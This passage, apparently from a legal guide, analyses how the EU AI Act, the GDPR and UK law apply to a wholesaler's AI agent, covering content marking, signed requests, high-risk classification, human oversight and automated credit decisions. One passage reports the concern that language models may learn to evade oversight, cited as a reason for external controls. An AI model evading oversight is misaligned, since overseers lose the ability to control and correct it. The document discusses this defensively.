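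At the wholesaler, a single ordinary task can produce some output that needs a mark and some that does not. If the agent orders 20 thermostats on a supplier's website, the order needs no mark. If it also types three sentences about delivery into the comments field, those sentences need one because a clerk will read them. However, the web form may discard any metadata, and the text is too short for a watermark. Under the Commission's test, a written review of the supplier needs a mark, but a star rating does not.

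The supplier therefore can't tell from the order whether an employee or an agent placed it. This matters if the quantity is wrong. A supplier that knew an agent had ordered 2,000 thermostats might telephone before shipping.

### Proving whose agent it is

Even from a perfect mark, the supplier would learn only that AI was involved. The Commission stresses that Article 50(2) concerns how content was produced, not who created it. Chan expects knowing that AI was involved to become less useful as AI content becomes common, and would trust a video call from an agent more if a known contact verifiably controlled the agent. The supplier in the example likewise needs to know whether the order came from the wholesaler's agent and whether that agent is authorised to spend the money.

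Signed web requests can answer the first of these questions. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe a method in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards. It works as follows:

1. The wholesaler creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one at an address on its own website.
2. The agent signs each request with the private key and includes the address, the time of signing and an expiry time.
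3. The supplier's website fetches the public key from that address and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the supplier can apply its own policy, such as accepting the order, limiting its size or asking for confirmation.

The check proves that someone holding a key published at that address signed the request. Meunier and Major state that it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. A fraudster can register a domain that resembles the wholesaler's and produce valid signatures from there, so the supplier has to know the wholesaler's real address in advance.

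At a minimum, the signature covers the name of the website and the agent's key address. Anyone who observes a request with only this minimum signed could reuse the signature with a different order on the same site until it expires, and the draft recommends an expiry time of no more than 24 hours. No standard component covers the body of the request, which usually contains the quantities in an order. The agent can add a hash of the body and sign that too. The draft makes this optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages, but a company whose agent places orders should treat it as compulsory.

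Digital wallets, applications that store official electronic attestations, could help with the second question, the agent's authority. Besides the EU's existing identity wallets, the Commission's guidelines mention the proposed European Business Wallets. An attestation might state that the agent acts for the wholesaler and may order spare parts worth up to €2,000. Biometric Update's *EU can rein in AI agents with EUDI Wallets and business wallets* reports that WE BUILD, a consortium working on these wallets, wants the EU to use them for agents' transactions, especially payments.

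The business wallets are not yet law. The Commission proposed them on 19 November 2025 (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation on the establishment of European Business Wallets*, 2026), and the Council settled its negotiating position in June. Member states were aiming for a final agreement before the end of 2026 (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *European business wallets*, 2026). The automated legislative tracker BILL showed the proposal still in negotiation with Parliament, with the last activity on 21 October (*Establishment of European Business Wallets*).

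Until such attestations are in use, the wholesaler can agree limits directly with its regular suppliers. It could give each supplier the address of its public key and a maximum order value, and name an employee who confirms anything larger. The supplier's software would then accept a signed order for 20 thermostats but hold one for 2,000, even if the wholesaler's own gate had let it through.

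## Human oversight when the agent's task is high-risk

The AI Act does not require anyone to approve what the agent does with the wholesaler's mailbox, customer records and invoices. If the company gives the agent a task from the act's high-risk list, such as ranking job applicants, the act requires human oversight from 2 December 2027. From then, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and the deployer must appoint people who are able to do so.

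### Tasks that make an agent high-risk

Most high-risk business agents fall into that category because their use is listed in Annex III of the act. The annex is an exhaustive list of specific uses in eight areas. The two that matter most to an ordinary company are employment and access to essential services, including credit. Whether a system is covered depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

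The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), or draft classification guidelines, explain the list with many examples. Applied to the wholesaler, they give roughly this picture:

| Task | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Match supplier invoices to orders and prepare payments | No | Annex III does not list it |
| Remind customers of unpaid invoices | No | The agent collects a debt and does not judge who may have credit |
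| Rank applicants for a warehouse job | Yes | It evaluates candidates |
| Judge a hotel company's ability to pay from its accounts | No | The listed use covers only natural persons |
| Judge a sole trader's ability to repay a loan from personal income | Yes | It evaluates a natural person's creditworthiness |
| Pass support cases to staff according to the product | No | It does not consider the employees' behaviour or traits |
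| Pass angry customers to whoever has calmed the most of them before | Yes | It allocates work based on individual behaviour |

The last row shows how a small change to the existing mailbox job could make it high-risk. The same entry in Annex III covers AI systems that monitor and evaluate employees' performance. If the wholesaler had its agent judge how carefully each approver reads, that would probably be high-risk too. A simple program that counts how many planted errors each approver catches is not an AI system, so the entry does not cover it.

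Credit is harder to classify. Many of the wholesaler's customers pay 30 days after delivery, and the agent could estimate which new customers are likely to pay on time. Sole traders count as natural persons even in their business dealings. But the European Commission also says that a system scoring the owner of an unincorporated business does not evaluate a natural person if it uses only business data. That distinction is hard to apply to a café owner who uses one bank account for both the business and the household.

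It is also unclear whether 30 days to pay counts as credit in this sense. The draft covers access to financial resources and essential services, which includes ordinary loans but excludes travel loans, for instance. Its examples concern lenders and credit agencies, not suppliers that offer such payment terms. Since the provider has to show that its system serves only non-essential purposes, it is safer for the wholesaler to have an employee assess sole traders and let the agent assess companies.

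The guidelines may still change, and even the final version will not bind the courts. They were due on 2 February 2026, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, but the European Commission did not publish the draft until 19 May. Secure Privacy, a vendor of compliance software, reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. The Commission does not appear to have adopted one by early December 2026.

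### Why approval does not change the category

According to the European Commission's draft, giving a person the final say through an approval gate does not take a company's agent out of the high-risk category. Human involvement does not change what a system is for, and the act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. For example, software that gives job applicants a risk score after a background check is high-risk even though a person formally reviews the files, because in practice the score heavily influences who advances.

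An agent's autonomy level is therefore a poor guide to its legal category. An agent that only ranks applicants is high-risk even at deVadoss's L0, while one that pays suppliers at L3 without human approval is not.

Splitting the task among several agents doesn't avoid the high-risk classification either. If several AI systems together materially influence a decision about an individual, the Commission assesses them as one system, and it expressly includes agents that work through linked actions. At the wholesaler, three jobs that are not credit checks on their own would together amount to one if the records job noted each sole trader's disputes, the invoice job calculated how late they usually pay, and the mailbox job used both to answer a request for a larger credit line.

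The linked actions must serve an intended high-risk purpose. If a salesperson refuses credit to a sole trader because of a misfiled complaint about an oven, that accident does not change the agent's intended purpose. But if the sales manager then tells staff to consult the agent's notes before granting credit, the wholesaler, as both provider and deployer, can hardly deny that it intends this use.

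If a vendor presents a general-purpose agent as suitable for almost any task and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as intended, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the vendor's website shows the agent shortlisting job candidates. According to Nannini and colleagues, such vendors can either exclude high-risk uses both contractually and technically, or design the platform to meet the high-risk requirements.

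The Commission's approach prevents vendors from profiting from uses they disclaim in small print. But it could be challenged, because the act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, and the draft infers that intention partly from what the provider does not say. Until a court decides, the wholesaler should describe its agent narrowly in its own documents. "Answers customers, maintains customer records and processes invoices" is safer than "handles any office task", and blocking the agent's access to job applications makes the description credible.

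### The exemptions and why profiling defeats them

Some systems with a use listed in Annex III are still exempt. Article 6(3) exempts a system that meets at least one of four conditions. The examples below, mostly adapted from the Commission's, show what the wholesaler's agent could do in recruitment without becoming high-risk:

- **Narrow procedural task.** The agent turns CVs into searchable records, schedules interviews or sends each applicant an acknowledgement.
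- **Improving completed human work.** It makes a recruiter's finished assessment easier to read without altering the conclusion.
- **Detecting patterns in past decisions.** It checks anonymised records of earlier hiring for inconsistencies, without influencing a current application.
- **Preparatory task.** It gives the recruiter the company's hiring rules that apply to the vacancy.

The European Commission wants authorities to interpret the conditions narrowly. Sorting applications by the vacancy named in them is procedural, but labelling them "useful" or "less useful" is a value judgement. An agent that writes job advertisements can be exempt if a recruiter supplies the required qualifications, but not if it invents the qualifications and then recommends candidates based on them.

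Human involvement matters here only as evidence of what the agent's task is. In an example from healthcare benefits, the Commission exempts a system that summarises medical reports because the case handler must still review the relevant information in the reports. A chatbot that answers the case handler's legal questions about an individual application is high-risk because its answers influence the decision. The exemption depends on the case handler actually reading the reports, which the experiments on approvers give some reason to doubt.

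None of the exemptions applies if the system profiles people. EU data-protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their work performance, economic situation or reliability. AI processing is always automated and CVs contain personal data, so a system that reads CVs is profiling if its aim is to evaluate such aspects of the applicants. Predicting whether an applicant will stay for two years is therefore profiling, while just filing the application under "warehouse" is not.

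This is why systems that rank applicants or score sole traders almost always remain high-risk. The exemptions are for systems that do not materially influence a decision, whereas a profile is itself a judgement that the decision-maker can adopt. Profiling someone other than the applicant also rules out an exemption. In another of the Commission's examples, a system that looks for deviations from past hiring decisions could qualify for an exemption, but loses it because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

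One paragraph of the draft, read literally, also excludes from the exemptions every AI system that forms part of an agentic system, even if it influences no decision. Interview scheduling would then be high-risk just because an agent does it. The paragraph cites an earlier passage by the wrong number, so it may only need editing. The more sensible reading follows that earlier passage, which limits the rule to linked actions that serve a high-risk purpose.

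The provider decides for itself whether an exemption applies. It must document its reasons, including why the system does no profiling, and register the system in an EU database before putting it into service. A market surveillance authority can overrule the decision and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

### What overseers must be able to do

Suppose the wholesaler goes ahead and extends its agent to rank applicants for warehouse jobs. Sixty people apply, the agent gives each a score, and a recruiter works through the list from the top. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that overseers have five abilities, which *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) also summarises:

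1. They understand what the system can and cannot do. The recruiter might need to know, for example, that the agent often misreads foreign qualifications.
2. They remain aware of their tendency towards automation bias.
3. They interpret the output correctly. The recruiter has to know whether a score of 82 is meaningfully better than 79.
4. They can decide not to use the output, and can override or reverse it.
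5. They can intervene or stop the system, for instance with a stop button, so that it halts in a safe state.

The provider can build the necessary oversight measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. The measures must be proportionate to the risk, the level of autonomy and the context. Nannini and colleagues infer that the act does not require a person to approve every decision in advance, even for a high-risk system. A company may instead monitor the agent as it works or review its actions afterwards, provided the remaining risk is acceptable. They consider later review insufficient where an irreversible action leaves an unacceptable risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Automatically rejecting a job applicant is probably such a case, because the job may be filled by the time someone notices the mistake.

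The second ability, awareness of automation bias, protects less than it seems to, because people can know about the bias and still be swayed by it, as the trial with AI-trained physicians showed. The wholesaler could do more than the wording requires by having the recruiter assess some applications before seeing their scores.

If the recruiter stops the agent after it has rejected 20 applicants, the remaining 40 should stay in the process. A safe stop must therefore apply to the applicant database as well as the model and the mail queue.

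Nannini and colleagues suggest that when a person puts one action on hold, the agent should continue with everything that does not depend on it. If each hold stopped all the work, a company might be tempted to reduce oversight. In a ranking, however, these dependencies can be easy to miss. If the recruiter disputes one applicant's score because the agent misread a forklift licence, the scores of all other applicants with that licence are also in doubt.

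They also point out that a language model may have learned to evade oversight, either from examples in its training text or because its training rewarded evasion, so they want controls outside the model, like the gate. But an external control can't give the recruiter the knowledge or time to judge an application. Nannini and colleagues cite the legal scholar Fink's warning that an overseer may become a "liability sponge", taking the blame for failures they could not realistically have prevented.

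### What the deployer must do

Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Where it controls the input data, it must make sure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. It must also monitor the system, suspend its use if the system may present a serious risk, report serious incidents, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

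An employer must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Deployers must tell people when a system listed in Annex III makes or helps make decisions about them. At the wholesaler, the second duty would cover job applicants, and both would cover employees whose tasks the agent allocates based on their past behaviour.

Under Article 27, a deployer that uses AI to evaluate people's creditworthiness must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it.

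Article 26 requires overseers to have the necessary authority. If company policy allows the recruiter to depart from the ranking only with a director's consent, the recruiter lacks the power to correct a mistake, however carefully they read the applications. The company would then have to give the recruiter that power or appoint the director as an overseer, with enough time to do the job.

### How far the levels, gate and labels go

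The table compares the main duties with the design's three parts, assuming that the ranking agent has a set autonomy level, that the gate holds every email to applicants and that each email carries a label.

| Duty | Levels | Gate | Labels | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits (Art. 14) | Partly met, if the company tested the agent to set the level | Untouched | Untouched | Error rates for different groups of applicants; training |
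| Stay aware of automation bias (Art. 14) | Untouched | Partly met, if it includes planted errors | Untouched | Warnings and practice at the ranking stage |
| Interpret the output (Art. 14) | Untouched | Partly met, if the screen shows the evidence | Untouched | The meaning of a score and the reasons for it |
| Override or reverse the output (Art. 14) | Partly met, by reserving decisions for a person | Met for emails; untouched for scores | Untouched | A way to change the ranking |
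| Stop the system safely (Art. 14) | Untouched | Partly met, by holding the mail queue | Untouched | A stop covering every tool and record |
| Assign competent overseers with authority (Art. 26) | Partly met, by stating who decides | Partly met, by naming an approver | Untouched | Training, time and the power to depart from the ranking |
| Monitor, suspend and report (Art. 26) | Partly met, by rules for demotion | Partly met, by its records | Untouched | Monitoring of the rankings; a procedure for incidents |
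| Keep logs for six months (Art. 26) | Untouched | Met for emails; untouched for scores | Untouched | A log of each ranking and its inputs |
| Inform workers (Art. 26) | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | A notice before use |
| Inform the people assessed (Art. 26) | Untouched | Untouched | Partly met, by revealing that AI is involved | A statement that the system helps to decide on their application |

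The design does not fully satisfy any of the duties. Its main weakness is that the gate checks messages, while the harm from a ranking happens before anyone writes one. If the recruiter reads only the top 15 applications, a qualified person ranked 40th has already lost the job, however carefully an approver later reads the rejection. The approver will see a polite message with the correct name, but nothing to show that the agent misread the CV.

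The recruiter can find some of these errors by also reading a random sample from the bottom of the list. Suppose the agent has wrongly ranked three of the 45 applicants below the cut-off. A sample of ten has a 54% chance of including at least one of them (1 − (35 × 34 × 33)/(45 × 44 × 43)). Over four similar vacancies, the chance of finding at least one error rises to about 95%, if the recruiter recognises the mistakes. A recruiter who finds an error should check all 45 applicants.

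The label also provides less information than Article 26 requires. An applicant who reads it learns that an AI agent wrote the email, but could still assume that a person chose the candidates. If the recruiter writes every email personally, the emails need no label, but applicants must still be told about the ranking. The simplest place for this notice is the job advertisement or the application form, where people see it before they apply.

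### What a new task or level can change in law

Under Article 25, a company that has bought a finished agent takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies such a system, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The European Commission notes that a contract can allocate the duties differently in the first case, and it is preparing separate guidelines on this article.

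The third situation can arise without any programming. Suppose a company buys an agent for customer mail, and the vendor's documents clearly exclude recruitment. A manager then connects the agent to the jobs mailbox and writes, "Rank these applicants and send me the best ten." This changes the agent's purpose and makes the company the provider of a high-risk system. The company now needs a risk-management process, technical documentation and an assessment that the system meets the act's requirements. The wholesaler, already a provider, would also need all three before it started the ranking.

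If the wholesaler raises the agent's autonomy level so that it can send payment reminders without approval, the agent's purpose stays the same and it does not become high-risk. For a system that is already high-risk, however, a higher level can be a substantial modification. The act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee in its initial assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's purpose. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, which the provider generally carries out itself for recruitment and credit systems.

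For example, the wholesaler's first assessment might assume that a recruiter reads every application before the agent rejects anyone. If the company later lets the agent reject everyone who scores below 40, the oversight described in that assessment no longer exists, so the company needs a new assessment. It could avoid this by assessing both arrangements at the start, including the tests the agent must pass before it may reject anyone, so that a planned promotion is a foreseen change. The person who approves promotions should therefore check the assessment as well as the correction rate.

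Moving an agent to a higher autonomy level could also end its exemption as an older system. If the wholesaler started using the agent to rank applicants in early 2027, later letting it reject applicants automatically instead of only making recommendations might well count as a significant design change and bring the system under the high-risk duties.

### Behavioural drift

Levels and assessments both assume that an agent goes on behaving roughly as it did in testing. Nannini and colleagues argue that this often fails for agents, and conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable behavioural drift cannot currently meet the act's requirements. They distinguish three kinds of change:

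- **Anticipated adaptation.** The agent chooses among documented tools or looks up information. If the provider tested and documented this behaviour, it is not a substantial modification.
- **Continued learning.** The system changes the underlying model using data from its work. If the provider did not plan and test this, the result may be a substantial modification.
- **Emergent drift.** The agent finds new ways to combine its tools, or builds up a memory that gradually alters its decisions, without anyone having changed it.

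They argue that, with the third kind, a provider that can't trace a change in the agent's behaviour can't know whether the agent is still within the range it assessed. The provider then can't show that it meets the requirements on accuracy, robustness, logging, human oversight and monitoring after launch. EU product law makes this harder because it developed around separate events, such as a software update. When an agent's memory grows by a few notes a day, there is no obvious moment for a new assessment.

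The word "currently" is inaccurate because the essential requirements apply to the uses in Annex III only from 2 December 2027, although Nannini and colleagues called them "already binding" in April 2026. The argument is still relevant to anyone building such an agent now.

If changes in an agent are truly "untraceable", its provider almost by definition can't demonstrate compliance. It is more useful to ask how many business agents have this problem. The wholesaler could give its ranking agent a fixed model version, fixed tools and instructions, and no memory between applications. The agent could still make mistakes, and its accuracy could fall if the applications changed, but it would have few ways to drift unnoticed.

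Language models can give different answers to the same input, so the company also needs to separate drift from random variation. It could, for example, run the same 200 old applications through the agent every month. If repeated runs of an unchanged agent produce different shortlisting decisions in 5% of cases, the company should expect about ten differences from the original run, with a standard deviation of about three. Random variation alone would produce 20 or more differences less than 1% of the time, so the company should investigate a result like that.

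This test only needs to show that the agent changed, not why. It can miss changes that affect a small group. If ten of the 200 applicants are over 60 and the agent starts reversing its decisions on half of them, the expected number of differences rises only from 10 to about 15. The company would have to check such groups separately and with more cases. If the agent has a memory, the test copy needs the same memory as the live agent, or the company will be testing a different system.

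Nannini and colleagues propose similar safeguards. A provider should save versions of the agent's tools, memory and policies at fixed intervals and monitor how far its behaviour drifts from the original assessment. If the drift exceeds a set limit, the provider should reassess the agent under a written procedure. They also cite a study by Rath that measured drift in multi-agent systems, which suggests that drift can sometimes be traced, although it did not progress steadily. They add that no mature methods exist for evaluating such systems.

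Their conclusion is therefore convincing for agents that keep a long-term memory, combine tools freely and leave no record of their earlier states, but it does not show that high-risk agents in general can't comply. It gives the wholesaler a good reason to keep the ranking agent simple and separate from the mailbox agent, whose memory of past correspondence helps it answer customers but should not influence the choice of employees.

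### The unfinished standard on human oversight

Article 14 does not specify how many cases an overseer may handle or how a company should test whether oversight works. Harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request, are supposed to supply this detail. Once the EU has published a standard's reference in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. Using the standards is voluntary.

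The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. By 21 October 2026, CEN and CENELEC had published one, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems. The others were still in development, including *AI Risk Management* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026), which went out for comment in May.

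The standard on human oversight is a draft. In April, Nannini and colleagues described it as part of a document that also covered logging and transparency. The standards bodies have since split that document. The first part of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) now covers only logging, and human oversight has its own third part, prEN 18229-3. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's entry for this draft, gives 7 August as the publication date and 7 October as the end of the German consultation.

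According to DIN, the draft contains terminology, requirements and guidance for any sector, and is mainly for organisations that market AI systems or put them into service. That includes the wholesaler. A company that only uses an agent it has bought is not the main audience, although its employees will oversee it.

On 27 November, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

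Existing international standards do not fill the gap. Vendors may advertise certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, but Nannini and colleagues point out that it creates no presumption of compliance with the act. The standard deals with risks to the organisation rather than the risks to outsiders that the act addresses. ISO/IEC 42105, an international guide to human oversight, was still a draft when they wrote. It is designed for systems that present separate results to a reviewer, which fits a ranked list of applicants better than a group of agents that pass work to one another.

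A company planning a high-risk agent for December 2027 therefore has to start from the text of the act. The wholesaler could write down how its recruiter will exercise each of the five abilities in Article 14, test this by planting ranking errors, and compare the results with the oversight standard once it is final.

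## Automated decisions about people under data-protection law

An agent outside the AI Act's high-risk category may still need human involvement, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts automated decisions about people whatever kind of system makes them. This restriction, in Article 22, already applies, whereas the AI Act's oversight duties start in December 2027. The maximum fine for a breach is also much higher, at €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, with no lower ceiling for small firms. Authorities must keep actual fines proportionate, so the wholesaler need not expect to pay half its yearly turnover for one mistake.

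### Which decisions Article 22 covers

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble gives the examples of automatically refusing an online credit application and recruiting without any human intervention. The GDPR protects natural persons, including sole traders, but not companies as such.

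| What the wholesaler's agent does alone | Does Article 22 apply? |
|---|---|
| Corrects a sole trader's postcode | Almost certainly not, because the effect is minor |
| Sends a sole trader a first payment reminder | Probably not, because the trader owes the money with or without the reminder |
| Refuses a sole trader a €30 refund as a gesture of goodwill | Probably not, because the trader has no right to it and the amount is small |
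| Closes a hotel company's credit account | No, because the decision is about a company |
| Closes a sole trader's credit account | Very likely |
| Rejects a job applicant | Yes |

A company may automate such a decision in only three cases: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person give their point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

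In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU called Article 22 a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person concerned never invokes it. The wholesaler could therefore break the law with an automated decision even if no customer complained about it.

### When an approved decision still counts as automated

The same judgment, usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency, gives good reason to doubt that a company can avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee approve whatever the agent recommends.

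A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her, it disclosed her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its business customers made the actual decisions. The Court of Justice of the EU rejected that argument. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. A German court had found that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases where a consumer's score is too low.

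The Court wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have made no decision and would owe the woman no explanation. The bank could not give her one either, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

If the wholesaler's agent writes "Close this account, high risk of non-payment" and an employee in accounts clicks "approve", then by analogy with SCHUFA the recommendation is already the decision, and the later approval doesn't change that. The analogy is imperfect because SCHUFA involved a score that one company passed to another, while the wholesaler controls both the recommendation and the final decision and is responsible for both. A court could therefore look only at the final step and ask whether the employee really made the decision.

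Both approaches lead to the same result when an employee clicks without reading, since only the agent has decided anything. They differ when a conscientious employee reads the file but gives the recommendation a lot of weight. The analogy might make even this decision automated. Until the Court rules on such a case, the wholesaler should make sure that its employees could reach their decisions without the recommendation.

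The Court did not define "strongly", and the share of recommendations that employees follow is a poor measure of it, because employees should follow a good agent's recommendations most of the time. It is more informative to compare decisions made with and without sight of the recommendation. Suppose the agent recommends closing 100 accounts. One employee reviews them without seeing the recommendations and closes 60, while a colleague who sees the recommendations closes 95. About 35 closures then seem to depend on the recommendation rather than the file. Some of the difference may arise because one employee is stricter, so each should decide half the cases blind. Experiments on automation bias suggest that a large gap would not be surprising.

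### The closed credit account

A café owner who trades under her own name buys from the wholesaler on 30 days' credit, up to €3,000. The agent's invoice job reviews overdue balances at night and may change an account's credit status.

| Time on Monday | What happens |
|---|---|
| 02:00 | The agent finds two late invoices and a note that the customer disputes payments. It closes the credit account. |
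| 07:30 | The owner's refrigerator has failed. She orders a new one for €1,800, and the web shop demands payment in advance. |
| 09:00 | The agent drafts an email telling her that the account is closed. The gate holds it. |
| 11:00 | An approver finds a polite text with the right name and the right balance, and releases it. |

The note was wrong because it came from the misfiled oven complaint. But the approver was checking an email, nine hours after the decision had taken effect and three and a half hours after it had first done harm. Rejecting the email would have made things worse, since the account would have stayed closed without the owner knowing why. If a system requires human approval only for communication, this decision goes unreviewed, however good the approver is.

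Article 22 very likely applies. The agent made the decision without human involvement. If the owner's contract entitles her to 30 days' credit, the closure has a legal effect because it ends that right. If the wholesaler may withdraw credit at any time, whether Article 22 applies depends on how seriously the closure affects her. A café that can't find €1,800 at once may have to throw away its stock and shut for several days, while one with enough cash can pay and stay open. The agent can't tell which case it is dealing with, so the wholesaler should treat every closure as significant.

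None of the three exceptions fits well. The wholesaler would struggle to argue that its contract makes an *automated* closure necessary when someone in accounts could decide the matter in ten minutes. It is also unlikely to find a national law that authorises automated closures. Explicit consent is possible in theory, but it must be freely given, and a trader who gets no credit without consenting has little choice.

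The remedy is to put the hold on the credit status itself. The agent may read the field and propose a change, but only an employee's login can edit it, so the status does not change at 02:00. In the morning the employee sees the two invoices, the original complaint behind the note, and alternatives to closure, such as a lower limit or a telephone call. The employee needs the authority to keep the account open against the agent's advice. The email goes out last, as a routine message.

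This hold has to cover every action that has the same effect as closing the account, such as cutting the limit from €3,000 to €50, shortening the payment term to zero days or setting a flag that makes the web shop demand advance payment. Sometimes waiting until morning is risky, for instance if a new customer places six large orders overnight. The agent could then pause those orders, provided the pause ends automatically at noon unless an employee extends it, so that a forgotten pause doesn't effectively close the account.

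### What the company must be able to explain

If the café owner asks why she lost her credit, the wholesaler can't just answer that the system rated her as a risk. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because she failed an automated credit check. The credit agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and withheld the rest as a trade secret. The information it disclosed even suggested that she was creditworthy.

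The Court held that people subject to such decisions have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, however complex the processing. The explanation must let them understand which of their data the company used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible. For a credit profile, the Court suggested that it could be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result.

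For the café owner, a good explanation might be: "We closed your account because two invoices were more than 20 days late and our records showed a payment dispute. Without the dispute, the account would have stayed open." She could then reply that there never was a dispute. The right to an explanation exists so that people can contest decisions, which they can't do without knowing the reasons.

The words "actually applied" are a problem for an agent built on a language model. If the wholesaler asks why the agent closed the account, the model will give a fluent answer, but it produces that answer after the decision, and the answer need not match what determined the result. The wholesaler has two better ways to find the reason. It can use the model only to collect the inputs and have ordinary software apply a written rule, which then serves as the explanation. Or it can rerun the case with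 one fact changed. If the agent closes the account in 19 of 20 runs with the note and in three of 20 without it, the note was a main reason. Rerunning the case works only if the wholesaler has kept the inputs and can still use the same model version.

Trade secrets can limit what a company has to disclose, but under the GDPR's preamble they should not be a reason to refuse all information. The wholesaler has few secrets here. It is more likely to have difficulty because it doesn't know how its rented model reached the result, which is a reason not to let the model make this decision.

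### The EU's plan to change Article 22

The EU has not adopted the proposed change to Article 22. It belongs to the part of the Digital Omnibus that deals with data, which is separate from the part that amended the AI Act in July 2026.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting the article to state when automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. A decision could also count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights organisations, objected that the new wording would replace a prohibition with a conditional permission.

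The member states partly reversed the proposed changes to Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a compromise text that seemed to drop the restructuring of the article. A later draft of 22 June, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), appears to restore the wording about a right. But it keeps the more practical change: a company is not barred from automating a decision just because a human could also take it.

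Today the café owner can argue that the wholesaler didn't need an automated closure because an employee could have handled it. Under the draft, this argument would fail, but the wholesaler would still have to show that the closure itself was necessary for the contract and let her contest it before a person.

The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and its wording may differ from the June draft. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, explains that talks can begin only once the European Parliament also has a position. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, reports that Parliament is expected to settle its position in February 2027. A company designing an agent now should therefore work from the existing Article 22.

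### The United Kingdom's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since gone further than the Commission proposes. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK version. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

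The UK also has a different starting point, generally allowing companies to automate significant decisions if they provide safeguards. It keeps tighter restrictions for decisions that use sensitive data such as health information. The company must tell the person about the decision, let them comment on it and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request.

If the wholesaler had customers in the UK, its agent could in principle close a sole trader's account there at 02:00, provided the wholesaler had a lawful basis for using the data and put the safeguards in place. The EU rule in effect requires a person to be involved before the decision is made, while the UK rule can be met by human review afterwards. This leaves a café without a refrigerator less protected, because an appeal takes time.

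The wholesaler owes the safeguards only if no employee was meaningfully involved in the decision. An employee who opens the invoices, reads the complaint and is free to keep the account open is meaningfully involved. If an employee approves 40 closures in two minutes, the wholesaler would be breaking the law by relying on those approvals to skip the safeguards. An employee who reads the agent's summary and agrees with it falls between these two cases. The reference to profiling counts against the company here, since a label such as "high risk of non-payment" is a profile, and the more the decision depends on it, the less the employee has contributed. Offering the safeguards for every closure, whoever approved it, is simpler and adds little work if the agent is usually right.

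The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, published a report on agentic AI in January 2026 that sets out early thoughts rather than rules. The ICO expects agents to quickly automate increasingly complex tasks and so make more automated decisions. It states that organisations remain responsible for the agents they develop, deploy or integrate. It also announced public consultations on new guidance for automated decisions, and a draft followed in March 2026. Draft guidance can change, so the wording of the Act is a firmer basis for a design.

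In a statement of 29 May, the ICO (2026) listed guidance specifically on agents and a code of practice on AI among its planned work for 2026/27. It gave no publication date for either.

### What the agent may read

The wrong note about the café owner could do harm only because the invoice job had access to it. Two principles in Article 5 of the GDPR limit such access, and they apply to all personal data, whether or not an automated decision follows. Purpose limitation requires a company to collect data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and not to use them in a way incompatible with those purposes. Data minimisation requires the data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose.

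An agent that can search the whole mailbox and customer database is hard to reconcile with purpose limitation and data minimisation. The ICO warns that companies may define purposes too broadly to allow for open-ended tasks, and it considers connecting an agent to databases it doesn't need poor implementation. "Helping to run the business" is too vague to be a specified purpose. The wholesaler should define a purpose for each task and then decide what data the task needs.

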